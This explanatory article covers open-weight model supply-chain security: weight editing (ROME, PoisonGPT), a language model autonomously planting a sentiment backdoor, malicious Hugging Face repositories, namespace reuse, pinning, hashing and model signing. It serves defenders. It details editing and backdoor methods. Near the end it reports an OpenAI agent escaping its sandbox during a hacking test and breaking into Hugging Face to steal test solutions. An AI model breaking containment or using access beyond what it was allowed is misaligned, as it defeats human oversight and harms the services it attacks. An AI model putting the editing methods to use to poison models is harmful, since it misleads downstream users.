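# Cheap weight editing and trust in the open-weight model supply chain

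## How an open model reaches its users and what a cheap edit can change

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves; the program that runs them is short and differs little between models. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models and the Chinese company DeepSeek does with its own. Anyone who has the files can run the model on a private machine, adapt it to a task, shrink it to fit a laptop and publish the result. They can also alter a small part of the weights so that the model gives one false answer, or misbehaves when a certain phrase appears, and publish that version under a reassuring name. Nobody can spot such a change by reading the numbers, and ordinary tests of ability rarely reveal it.

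A model's weights are stored in named arrays called tensors, and a large model has hundreds of them. Most of the weights are in matrices, each belonging to one layer of the network. Publishers usually ship them in safetensors, a file format that holds tensors and no executable code. Some older formats could run a program on the machine that opened them. People who run models at home more often want GGUF, which packs the weights, some metadata, and a chat template into a single file. The chat template arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. GGUF weights are usually quantized, meaning that each number takes fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four, for example, cuts the memory the model needs to about a quarter and loses a little precision.

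### From the publisher to the user

Most open models reach users through a model hub, a site where anyone can upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, a page that holds its files and is named after the account and the model. For example, "Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B" is the model Qwen3.8-27B uploaded by the account Qwen. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in the autumn of 2026, and the company had counted 13 million users in 2025. About two million new repositories appeared in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report.

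华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report, reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. An attacker who uploads a bad model under an unknown name will therefore probably reach almost nobody, so the repositories that matter are the few that people already use.

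Several people other than the original publisher may handle a model before it reaches users. One person may fine-tune it by training it further on new examples. Another may convert the files to a different format or quantize them. Someone else may merge the model, combining its weights with those of other models without further training, or publish an adapter, a small file of weight changes that the user applies to a base model. Each of these results is a derivative, meaning a model made from another model's weights. A company may then build the derivative into an application whose customers never see the repository it came from.

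People now usually encounter open models as derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, puts the number of Qwen derivatives alone at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. It names Unsloth, an account that mainly republishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-tune form, as the third-largest source that others build on. 凤凰网 reports that the Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Large companies also release derivatives. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters (individual weights) released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models.

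On Hugging Face's page of trending models, some third-party copies had far more downloads than the publishers' originals. A 40-billion-parameter model named flint had about 14,000 downloads from its publisher's repository and 178,000 from Unsloth's GGUF version. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 117,000 from DeepSeek and 1.38 million from a quantized copy by the account ISTA-DASLab. These counts are rough, since one person may fetch several files, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about twelve to one. The same page also listed "abliterated" and "uncensored" models, hobbyists' names for versions whose weights someone has edited to remove the tendency to refuse requests.

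No hub checks that a derivative is what its uploader says it is. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the dangers of model editing, pointed out that an uploader can claim to have improved a known model with certain data and settings, and neither the platform nor any third party verifies the claim.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known demonstration of the problem dates from July 2023, when two employees of the security company Mithril Security changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the open research group EleutherAI, and put the edited model on Hugging Face. Huynh and Hardouin describe the steps in *PoisonGPT*. They downloaded the original and wrote a short request with three parts: a sentence pattern, the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer, "Yuri Gagarin". Then they ran ROME, a published editing method with public code.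 The edited model named Gagarin when asked who first set foot on the moon, but answered another question correctly.

They uploaded the edited model under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. To show that a hub could not easily screen out such a model, they ran the original and edited versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark on toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. A hub that required a minimum ToxiGen score would have accepted the edited copy if it accepted the original.

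PoisonGPT had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled its repository, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), so few people were exposed. The page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but the notice did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders were most likely people who already knew about the experiment. Mithril was also about to sell a product for proving where a model came from, and Hugging Face's spokeswoman said the framing served as an advertisement for the company. But she agreed that existing methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour.

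### The size of the edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test a theory about where language models store facts. Each layer of such a model contains a small two-step network. The first matrix expands the incoming signal into a long vector, and the second, the down-projection, compresses the result. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a lookup table. The key is a vector that encodes a subject, and the output is a vector that encodes what the model associates with that subject. ROME changes a fact by changing the output for one key.

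The edit replaces the matrix W with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are vectors and uvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th number in u and the j-th number in v. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank one, hence the name. ROME arrives at the two vectors in three steps. It runs the model on short texts that end in the subject and averages the signal at the subject's last word, which gives the key k. It then searches for an output t that would make the model say "Yuri Gagarin", with a penalty for disturbing the model's general idea of what the subject is. Finally it sets

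v = C⁻¹k and u = (t − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises which keys turn up in ordinary text (Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia). Putting k into the new matrix shows that this works: W′k = Wk + u(vᵀk) = Wk + (t − Wk) = t. For any other key q the output moves by u(vᵀq), which is close to nothing when q has little in common with k. So the same formula accounts for the edit's precision and for its leaks, since a key that resembles k moves part of the way with it.

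In GPT-J the down-projection matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. That is 67.1 million numbers, or about 1.1% of the model's six billion weights. ROME changes one such matrix, in a single layer; *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J. The vectors u and v specify the whole change with 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, about three for every million weights in the model. Applying the change shifts nearly every entry of the matrix a little, and anyone who has the original can find the altered tensor within minutes by comparing the two files. The edit is hard to find for people without the original who can only query the edited copy.

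### Why benchmarks miss it

Suppose an edit spoils the answers to a fraction p of the prompts people might send, and a tester draws n prompts at random. The chance that none of them is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. If the edit affects one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it with probability e^(−0.01), or about 99%. The tester would need roughly three million prompts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected prompt.

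A hit is also not the same as a discovery. Benchmarks report a score, and one more wrong answer among 10,000 lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point. The arithmetic for a test of 10,000 prompts, assuming that every affected answer turns from right to wrong, runs as follows:

| Share of prompts affected | Chance that the test misses all of them | Average fall in the score (percentage points) |
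|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.1 |

If a model gets 80% of such a test right, its score will vary by about 0.4 points from one random draw of questions to the next, so a tester who looked only at scores couldn't distinguish even the change in the last row from noise. Comparing the original and the suspect copy answer by answer is more sensitive. But legitimate fine-tuning and quantization also change some answers, so the tester must then work out which changes came from a malicious edit.

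All of this assumes that the tester does not know where to look. A tester who does can expose PoisonGPT with one question about the moon landing. But the attacker chooses which fact to change and can pick one that no benchmark covers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger as well, and can make p as small as they like.

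### What the objections leave standing

An edit can affect prompts other than its target, contrary to Huynh and Hardouin's claim that the edited model stays accurate on all of them. Meng and colleagues made 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, each replacing a true fact with a false one. When they rephrased the edited question, the model ranked the false answer above the true one in 99.1% of cases. They also tested neighbouring subjects for which the original answer was still correct. The unedited model ranked that answer above the false one 83.0% of the time, and the edited models did so 78.9% of the time. The edits also worked in only one direction, so changing a model's answer to "the Space Needle is in" does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for. An edited model can therefore contradict itself, and a patient examiner who is already testing related prompts has a fair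 chance of noticing, but the examiner must first find the right subject. If leakage made the moon-landing edit affect one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in a million, as in the third row of the table, a test of 10,000 prompts would have a better than even chance of including an affected prompt, but the score would barely change.

The impersonation was weaker than the edit. A victim had to leave out the "h" in "EleutherAI", and Huynh and Hardouin concede that this is a user error and easy to defend against, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its account. Lookalike names are a real but fairly simple problem, and the attack did not need a lookalike name. Someone can offer a quantized copy of a popular model under their own account name without deceiving anyone about who they are, and the download counts above suggest that users routinely take such copies from third parties.

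ToxiGen was a poor choice of test because it concerns hateful language, and we shouldn't expect it to detect a changed fact about space travel. The 0.1% difference is therefore weak evidence that the edit was well hidden. A broad test of factual knowledge would have been fairer. However, the calculation above does not depend on ToxiGen, and it gives little reason to think that a broader test would have caught the edit unless one of its questions was about the moon landing.

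PoisonGPT was a demonstration that this kind of attack is possible, so it doesn't show how often real attacks happen. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the supply chain for open models, reports that attackers have already exploited some of its weaknesses, and lists the replacement of a model with something malicious, such as malware, among the risks. Scanners can look for malicious code, but a false fact in the weights contains no code, so if few cases are known, that may be partly because they are hard to find.

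### What an edit costs now

Weight editing was fast from the start. Meng and colleagues needed about two seconds on one professional graphics card to change a fact in GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, once they had computed the summary C. In later figures collected by Youssef and colleagues, changing ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model took almost 170 seconds with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many facts at once, and less than seven seconds with a method that trains a helper network beforehand. One technique for planting backdoors needed 15 example texts and two minutes. Free software libraries let users run these methods with a few lines of code.

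By late 2026, a person could plant a backdoor in a model's weights without understanding the method. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an inexpensive language model a plain-text description of a backdoor and let it work out the weight changes alone. The backdoor was meant to make a target model call positive reviews negative whenever a certain symbol followed the prompt. The 18 runs cost an average of $1.74 and took an average of 16.5 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The edited models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general ability.

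The target models had between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, so these figures do not show what it would cost to edit a model a hundred times larger, where the main expense would probably be the hardware to load it. Small models still matter because, among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to 华尔街见闻.

### Four meanings of "I trust this model"

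Because editing a model takes so few resources, anyone who downloads one has to ask what exactly they are trusting. "I trust this model" can mean four different things. Trust in its origin means believing that the files come from the publisher whose name they carry. Trust in its integrity means believing that the bytes on the user's disk are the ones the publisher released. For a derivative, trust in its faithfulness means believing that someone applied the stated operation, such as a conversion to GGUF, to the stated original and did nothing else. Trust in its behaviour means believing that the model behaves as described, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

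People easily confuse these. Everyone who downloaded PoisonGPT presumably received exactly the bytes Mithril uploaded, so checking the file against the uploader's fingerprint would have succeeded without revealing that the origin was false. An honest quantized copy differs from the original almost everywhere, so it fails a comparison with the publisher's files even though nobody has tampered with it. The user instead needs evidence that the conversion was faithful. That evidence can't rule out an earlier edit, since a perfectly faithful conversion of an edited model preserves the edit.

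Of the four claims, users care most about the one about behaviour, and proving the other three does not prove it. A publisher can release a model under its real name, with every byte intact, after training it badly or on poisoned data. An outsider cannot check the model by repeating the training and comparing results, because, as Huynh and Hardouin note, randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to arrive at the same weights twice.

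## Finding the publisher's own repository

To check where a model comes from, a user has to get from the model's name to the account that its publisher controls. A name like "privacy-filter" settles nothing, because any account on Hugging Face can give it to a repository. Only the account name, the "openai" in "openai/privacy-filter", is unique, and someone other than the famous organisation may have registered it. The safest route has four steps:

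1. Open the publisher's own website, not the hub's search page.
2. Follow the publisher's link to the repository.
3. Check whether the hub has verified the organisation, and for which web domain.
4. Download one exact version, named by its full commit identifier, instead of whatever the repository holds that day.

This takes a few minutes and costs nothing. In May 2026 attackers took advantage of people who start from the hub's own listings instead.

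### The fake Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a small open model that finds and masks personal information in text. OpenAI announced it on its own website with links to Hugging Face and GitHub, so anyone who started from the announcement would have reached "openai/privacy-filter". On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a different repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

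The attackers copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. They changed the instructions to ask users to download the whole repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function that was named as if it checked the files' integrity but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, this led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, while on Linux and macOS it failed silently.

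The harmful code was in a script, which a careful user could have read before running it. But the attackers could have used the same copied model card to pass off edited weights as the originals.

This upload, from an unknown account, reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. It also found six repositories under another account, "anthfu", with a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same address. Most were named as if they were GGUF copies or variants of popular models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The same people probably ran both accounts, posing as a publisher on one and as one of the many third parties who convert other people's models on the other.

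### What the popularity signals were worth

The download count was very weak evidence. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, by default a small one called config.json. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching the file. The hub's documentation for publishers adds that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user. A script can therefore raise the count without downloading any weights. Reaching 244,000 in 18 hours takes about four requests a second, which one ordinary computer could manage unless the hub blocked or filtered them. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a stricter rule for datasets, which counts everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download.

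News coverage treated the download count as a count of victims. Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that malware had been distributed to more than 240,000 computers. The download count is not enough to support that claim. Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script, and it may be far smaller.

Likes are harder to fake because each one needs an account, but the attackers evidently had plenty. HiddenLayer found that, of the 667 accounts, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Such a name doesn't prove that an account is fake, but it would be very odd for 98.5% of the real users who liked a model to have one. The trending position probably added no independent evidence, assuming that the hub calculates it from recent downloads and likes.

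The model card was not evidence of origin, because harmless copies carry it too. 80AD's repository, *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, presents OpenAI's description under another account name and shows no sign of malice.

Even genuine popularity is weak evidence of who controls a repository today. A repository keeps its likes and download count when its owner renames or transfers it, according to a July 2026 answer in the forum thread *How to change your username*. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, moving a repository between organisations requires administrator rights in the old one, so a stranger would need a willing seller or a stolen account to take one over, along with its likes and downloads.

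### What the verified badge proves

Hugging Face shows a "Verified" badge on some organisations' pages, including OpenAI's, which has carried one next to the address openai.com. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* ties the badge to a verified email domain and lists it as a feature of paid plans. Someone at Hugging Face reviews each request first, according to a forum reply in *Organization email domain pending verification*.

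The badge is therefore good evidence that the organisation on the hub is connected to a particular domain. The user still has to know that the domain is the publisher's, since an impostor could register a lookalike domain and might get a badge for it. A missing badge is weaker evidence, because a small, genuine publisher may not have paid for a plan or asked for verification.

The badge also doesn't show that the company's management approved a particular upload. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, any user with a matching email address can join an organisation that has set a domain, although administrators on paid plans can require approval for each new member. OpenAI's page has listed 115 members. An attacker who takes over the account of any member with upload rights can publish under the company's name.

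A well-known name without a badge deserves suspicion, as volunteers from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, discovered. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, reported that somebody already held the account name "debian". He couldn't join that organisation and concluded that nobody had linked it to the project's domain. While he asked Hugging Face for the name, he set up a temporary organisation called "DebianOrg", so for a time the real project had the less convincing name.

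### When a stranger takes over an old name

A user can find the right account and still receive the wrong files later, if the account changes hands. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how this could happen on Hugging Face. When an organisation deleted its account, the name became available again. Anyone could register it, create a repository with the old model's name and upload different files. Every program that requested the model by its old name would then receive the new files.

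After a deletion, requests fail with a "not found" error until someone claims the name, which gives users some warning. A transfer can hide the change completely. Suppose company A sells its models to company B, moves them to B's account and later deletes its own account. The hub redirects requests for A's old addresses to B, so programs that use those addresses keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger then registers A's name and uploads a model under the old title, the hub stops redirecting and serves the stranger's files.

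Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In each, they found several models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each test, they registered one of the available names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the model through the catalogue, they gained access to the environment it ran in. Google's green check mark did not protect against this, because it meant only that the model could run on Vertex AI. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also listed several vulnerable models, and thousands of public code projects referred to names that a stranger could claim.

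Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano mention no similar change at Microsoft, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has fixed the problem since. In July 2026, a forum user answering in *How to change your username* searched the public documentation and found no rule on whether an organisation's old name stays reserved after a rename. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for May and June 2026 lists no change to account names, though it does list a way to publish from automated systems without storing a secret access key that a thief could steal.

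There are honest reasons to release a name. In an older forum thread, *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, users who had made a naming mistake asked to have their accounts deleted so that they could start again. A hub could still protect the names that many people depend on. GitHub does this for container images, which are packaged programs. When an owner renames their account, GitHub permanently retires the full name of any public image with more than 5,000 downloads, according to its *Username reference*.

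### Pinning a download

Users can choose exactly which version of a model they download without waiting for the hub to change its rules. Hugging Face keeps each repository in Git, a system that records every version of a set of files. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by 40 characters that it calculates from the files and their history. Users get "main" by default, but that name refers to a different commit after each update. Requesting a particular commit instead is called pinning the download.

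The genuine Privacy Filter repository makes a convenient example. Its page, OpenAI's *privacy-filter*, has shown a history of eight commits, the latest abbreviated to 7ffa9a0. In Python, a pinned download looks like this:

```python
model = AutoModelForTokenClassification.from_pretrained(
    "openai/privacy-filter",
    revision="7ffa9a0...",   # replace with all 40 characters
)
```

The user copies the full 40-character identifier from the commit history. Seven characters are too few because they allow only 16⁷ (about 268 million) combinations, and someone who controls the repository could produce a new commit with the same first seven characters within minutes. Matching all 40 is computationally infeasible. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes, loads through a separate call and also needs to be pinned to that commit.

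| Substitution | Does the pin stop it? |
|---|---|
| The publisher, or a thief using its account, uploads new files after the user chose the pin | Yes, the user still gets the old version |
| Someone moves a branch or version label to other files | Yes, the pin ignores labels |
| A stranger registers the abandoned account name and uploads different files | Yes, the download fails because the new repository has no such commit |
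| The user chose a commit in an impostor's repository | No |
| The chosen version already contained bad files | No |
| A script in the repository fetches something from another site | No, the pin fixes the script but not what it fetches |
| An intruder in the hub's own systems replaces files | Not reliably, since the user depends on the hub to send the right version |

Pinning fixes the version a user downloads, whether the repository is the original or a copy. If a user had pinned the fake Privacy Filter, the attackers could still have changed what it installed, because they kept the command on the text-sharing site and could replace it without changing the repository.

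A publisher's account can also contain files that the publisher did not make. The genuine repository includes a version of the weights in ONNX, another format for running models. Its history suggests that this version was added through a pull request, the usual way for outsiders to propose changes. A Hugging Face employee made the latest commit. Neither is sinister, but the account name doesn't guarantee that OpenAI made every file, which matters to users who trust only its own work.

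Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's production systems. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Some developers now enforce pinning automatically. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security mistakes, has a rule called *B615* that flags any Hugging Face download that names no version or only a branch or label. In one of NVIDIA's own products, the code in *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* stops with an error by default if a model has no pinned version on the company's list. Pinning keeps out fixes as well as attacks, so someone has to review each new version and decide when to move to it.

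### Copies on other sites

None of this carries over to other sites. Ollama, a program for running models at home, has its own online library, and ModelScope is a separate hub run by Alibaba. Each site registers its own accounts, so the owner of a name on Hugging Face may not own the same name on ModelScope. A verified badge on one site doesn't apply on another, and a commit identifier from one site usually won't match any on the other, because whoever copied the repository started a new commit history.

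Users of a mirror should therefore go back to the first step and check whether the publisher links to that page. OpenAI directs questions about its open-weight language models to its Hugging Face pages and does not support Ollama, which it treats as third-party software. Cloud catalogues add another intermediary. AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026) announced that Amazon's customers could get Privacy Filter through SageMaker JumpStart. Those customers rely on Amazon to have taken the right files from the right place.

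Removing a model from one site doesn't automatically remove copies on other sites either. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported in November that a copy of one of the models was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the originals. If the publisher doesn't link to a mirror, a user can compare the mirror's files with the publisher's, provided the mirror hasn't converted them.

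## Checking files against the publisher's hashes and signatures

A user who has found the publisher's repository can check whether a copy from elsewhere, such as a mirror or a colleague's disk, is identical to the publisher's file by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every bit of a file. Hugging Face uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25.

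A 50-gigabyte file of weights works the same way. Changing one weight very slightly gives the file a completely different hash. An attacker who wanted an edited file to keep the original's hash would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ variants, and a computer that had tried a trillion a second since the Big Bang would have got through about 2⁹⁸. Nobody has published a practical shortcut for SHA-256, so users can treat two files with the same hash as the same file. The moon-landing edit in PoisonGPT barely changed a benchmark score, but it changed the file's hash as completely as retraining the model would have.

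### Comparing hashes on Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the hub keeps the SHA-256 hash of each large file's contents, its size in bytes and a separate "Xet hash", which the company's Xet storage system uses to find the file. Both hashes are 64 characters long, so a user can easily copy the wrong one and conclude that an exact copy is fake.

A reader can also mistake a checksum file's own hashes for a model's. The page for Nbardy's *holycene-diffusers / checksum.sha256* displays a SHA-256 hash beginning daaf3453 and a Xet hash beginning 41146975. Both are hashes of the checksum file, which is only 64 bytes long and, judging by its name, contains a hash itself.

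To check a file by hand, the user opens its page at the pinned commit and compares the SHA-256 value listed there with the hash of the local file, computed with `sha256sum` on Linux, `shasum -a 256` on a Mac or `Get-FileHash` on Windows. Large models come in several files, and each must be checked separately. A 27-billion-parameter model at sixteen bits per parameter takes up 54 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes about a minute.

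Hugging Face's command-line tool can check a whole repository at once:

```
hf cache verify openai/privacy-filter --fail-on-missing-files --fail-on-extra-files
```

The developer who proposed the command, hanouticelina, explained that it lists the files on the hub for each version, matches them to the local copies and compares checksums. For small files that the hub keeps directly in Git, it uses Git's hash instead of SHA-256. The last two options make the check fail if a file is missing or if the local folder has one that the hub doesn't. Extra files matter because an added script can do harm even when all the weights match.

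### What a match proves

If the file and the hash come from the same site, a match proves that the download arrived undamaged, but not who made the file. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account and uploads edited weights, the hub will display the correct hash of the edited file. Anyone who can replace the weights can also replace a checksum file stored in the same repository.

A match is stronger evidence that a file is authentic when the user got the hash from a different source than the file. The hash might come from the publisher's website, the user's earlier notes or, for a file on ModelScope, the publisher's page on Hugging Face. An attacker would then have to control both sources. But the user needs a trustworthy hash for every file of every release.

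With digital signatures, a user needs only one thing per publisher from a trusted source, which is the publisher's public key. The publisher keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign the hashes of its files. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Once a user has the right public key, they can check all of the publisher's later releases with it, wherever the files come from.

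### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that puts one signature on a whole set of files: weights, configuration, tokenizer and anything else the publisher includes. It works as follows:

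1. The publisher's program hashes every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash those in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, in a standard layout known as an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the manifest with a bare key, with a key that a certificate ties to a name, or through Sigstore, a free signing service.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a user needs to check them, such as the certificate, in one small file next to the model.
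5. The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the manifest.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix and match signed files. For example, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would still be valid. That combination would fail verification against a single manifest.

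Signing has traditionally required publishers to keep a private key secret for years, a weakness that Sigstore addresses. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that account for just long enough to sign one model. It also records the signature and the certificate in a public log. The certificate soon expires, but users can still check the signature years later because the log entry shows that it was made while the certificate was valid. An automated training system can sign under its own identity in the same way.

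According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log also helps against a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. The insider can still do so, but not secretly, because the log publicly records the signature under the company's identity. This only helps if someone at the company watches the log for unexplained signatures.

### Signing a model and then changing one weight

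Red Hat works through an example with Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small language model from IBM. After downloading the repository, the user runs

```
model_signing sign granite-3.2-2b-instruct
```

and logs in through a web page. The program writes a file named `model.sig`. The manifest inside it looks roughly like this, with invented hashes:

```
config.json                         3f1c09ab...
tokenizer.json                      a90b77e2...
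model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    71de5c40...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    c4558b1f...
```

To verify the model, the user has to state who should have signed it and through which login provider:

```
model_signing verify sigstore --signature model.sig \
    --identity "signer@example.com" \
    --identity_provider "LOGIN_PROVIDER" \
    granite-3.2-2b-instruct
```

The program prints "Verification succeeded". In Red Hat's example, the user then deletes `config.json` and runs the command again, and the program reports a signature mismatch.

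Changing a single weight has the same effect. A safetensors file ends with tensor data, so this short program alters the last weight in the file by flipping its lowest bit:

```python
path = "..."                    # any safetensors file in the folder
with open(path, "r+b") as f:
    f.seek(-2, 2)               # the last 16-bit weight
    low_byte = f.read(1)[0]
    f.seek(-2, 2)
    f.write(bytes([low_byte ^ 1]))
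```

In the 16-bit format that most language models use, this normally changes the weight by less than one percent, and no benchmark would detect the difference. But the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails. Changing the manifest to match would invalidate its signature, and if the attacker signed the new manifest with their own account, the signer's identity would be wrong. To pass all three checks, the attacker needs to sign as the publisher.

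The person following the example, not IBM, signs the copy, so "Verification succeeded" means that the files haven't changed since that person signed them. The model could already have been edited when they downloaded it.

### Who signs, and why so few do

NVIDIA has signed all its models in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). IBM announced in October 2025 that its Granite 4.0 models would come with signature files. People from Google, Red Hat, Meta, Microsoft and Intel worked on the standard, but those companies don't necessarily sign their own releases. It is unclear how many Hugging Face repositories have a signature, or whether the large Chinese publishers have started signing. Users can look for a signature file, such as `model.sig`, in a model's repository.

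The work of checking signatures probably limits the adoption of signing more than the work of signing itself, which takes one command and a few minutes of hashing. A signature helps only users who check it, and to do so they must install a separate program and know which identity to expect. No common directory lists which identity should sign for Qwen or DeepSeek.

Hubs could do much of this work. Sigstore built its software so that a hub could verify signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page. When the first stable version came out, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what came out of training. Red Hat at the time listed integration with Hugging Face only as a hope for the future. NVIDIA had an easier task because it runs both the catalogue and the process that publishes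 models to it.

Signatures also don't reach the many people who download converted copies, since the publisher's signature can't cover someone else's GGUF version.

### When someone breaks into the hub

Signatures matter most if an attacker gets into the hub itself, because the hub's own hashes are then no longer reliable. AI agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its sandbox during a test of its hacking skills. It apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and went there to steal them.

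The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and obtained production credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

They do not seem to have altered any models. Hugging Face reported in its first disclosure, on 16 July, that it had found no sign of tampering with models and had checked that its published software packages were clean. According to the later, firmer reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and no other models, datasets or packages were affected. This fits the agents' apparent motive, since editing weights would not have helped them find the solutions.

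Still, users have to trust Hugging Face's account, which is based on its own logs and those it recovered from the agents. Anyone who had recorded a model's hashes before the intrusion began on 9 July could have compared them afterwards to see whether that model had changed. Popular models already have some protection of this kind, because thousands of people keep older copies and one of them might notice a changed hash. If the publisher signed the files outside the hub, every user could check them, including those who had never downloaded the model before.

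A hub can also be vulnerable through the services around it. In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could take over a Hugging Face service that converted older model files to safetensors. The service had to open the files that users gave it, so a malicious file in the older format could run code there and steal the credentials of the service's official bot. The bot sent converted weights to repositories as pull requests, so an attacker with its credentials could have offered altered weights to any repository under the bot's name. HiddenLayer did not report finding any altered models.

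In that scenario the publisher's existing signature would not cover the bot's new files, so a strict check would reject them. But if the publisher accepted the pull request and re-signed the whole repository without looking closely, the new signature would cover the attacker's weights too. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends and to add another signature at publication, so that anyone can see whether the weights changed between the two signings.

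The table compares the two checks, assuming that the user insists on a signature from the right publisher:

| What happened | Hash shown on the download page | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The connection corrupted the download | Fails | Fails |
| A mirror edited the weights | Matches | Fails |
| A thief uploaded edited weights through the publisher's hub account | Matches | Fails, unless the thief can also sign |
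| An intruder replaced both the file and the hash in the hub's systems | Matches | Fails |
| The hub sent an older version that the publisher also signed | Matches | Passes |
| Someone edited the weights before the publisher signed them | Matches | Passes |

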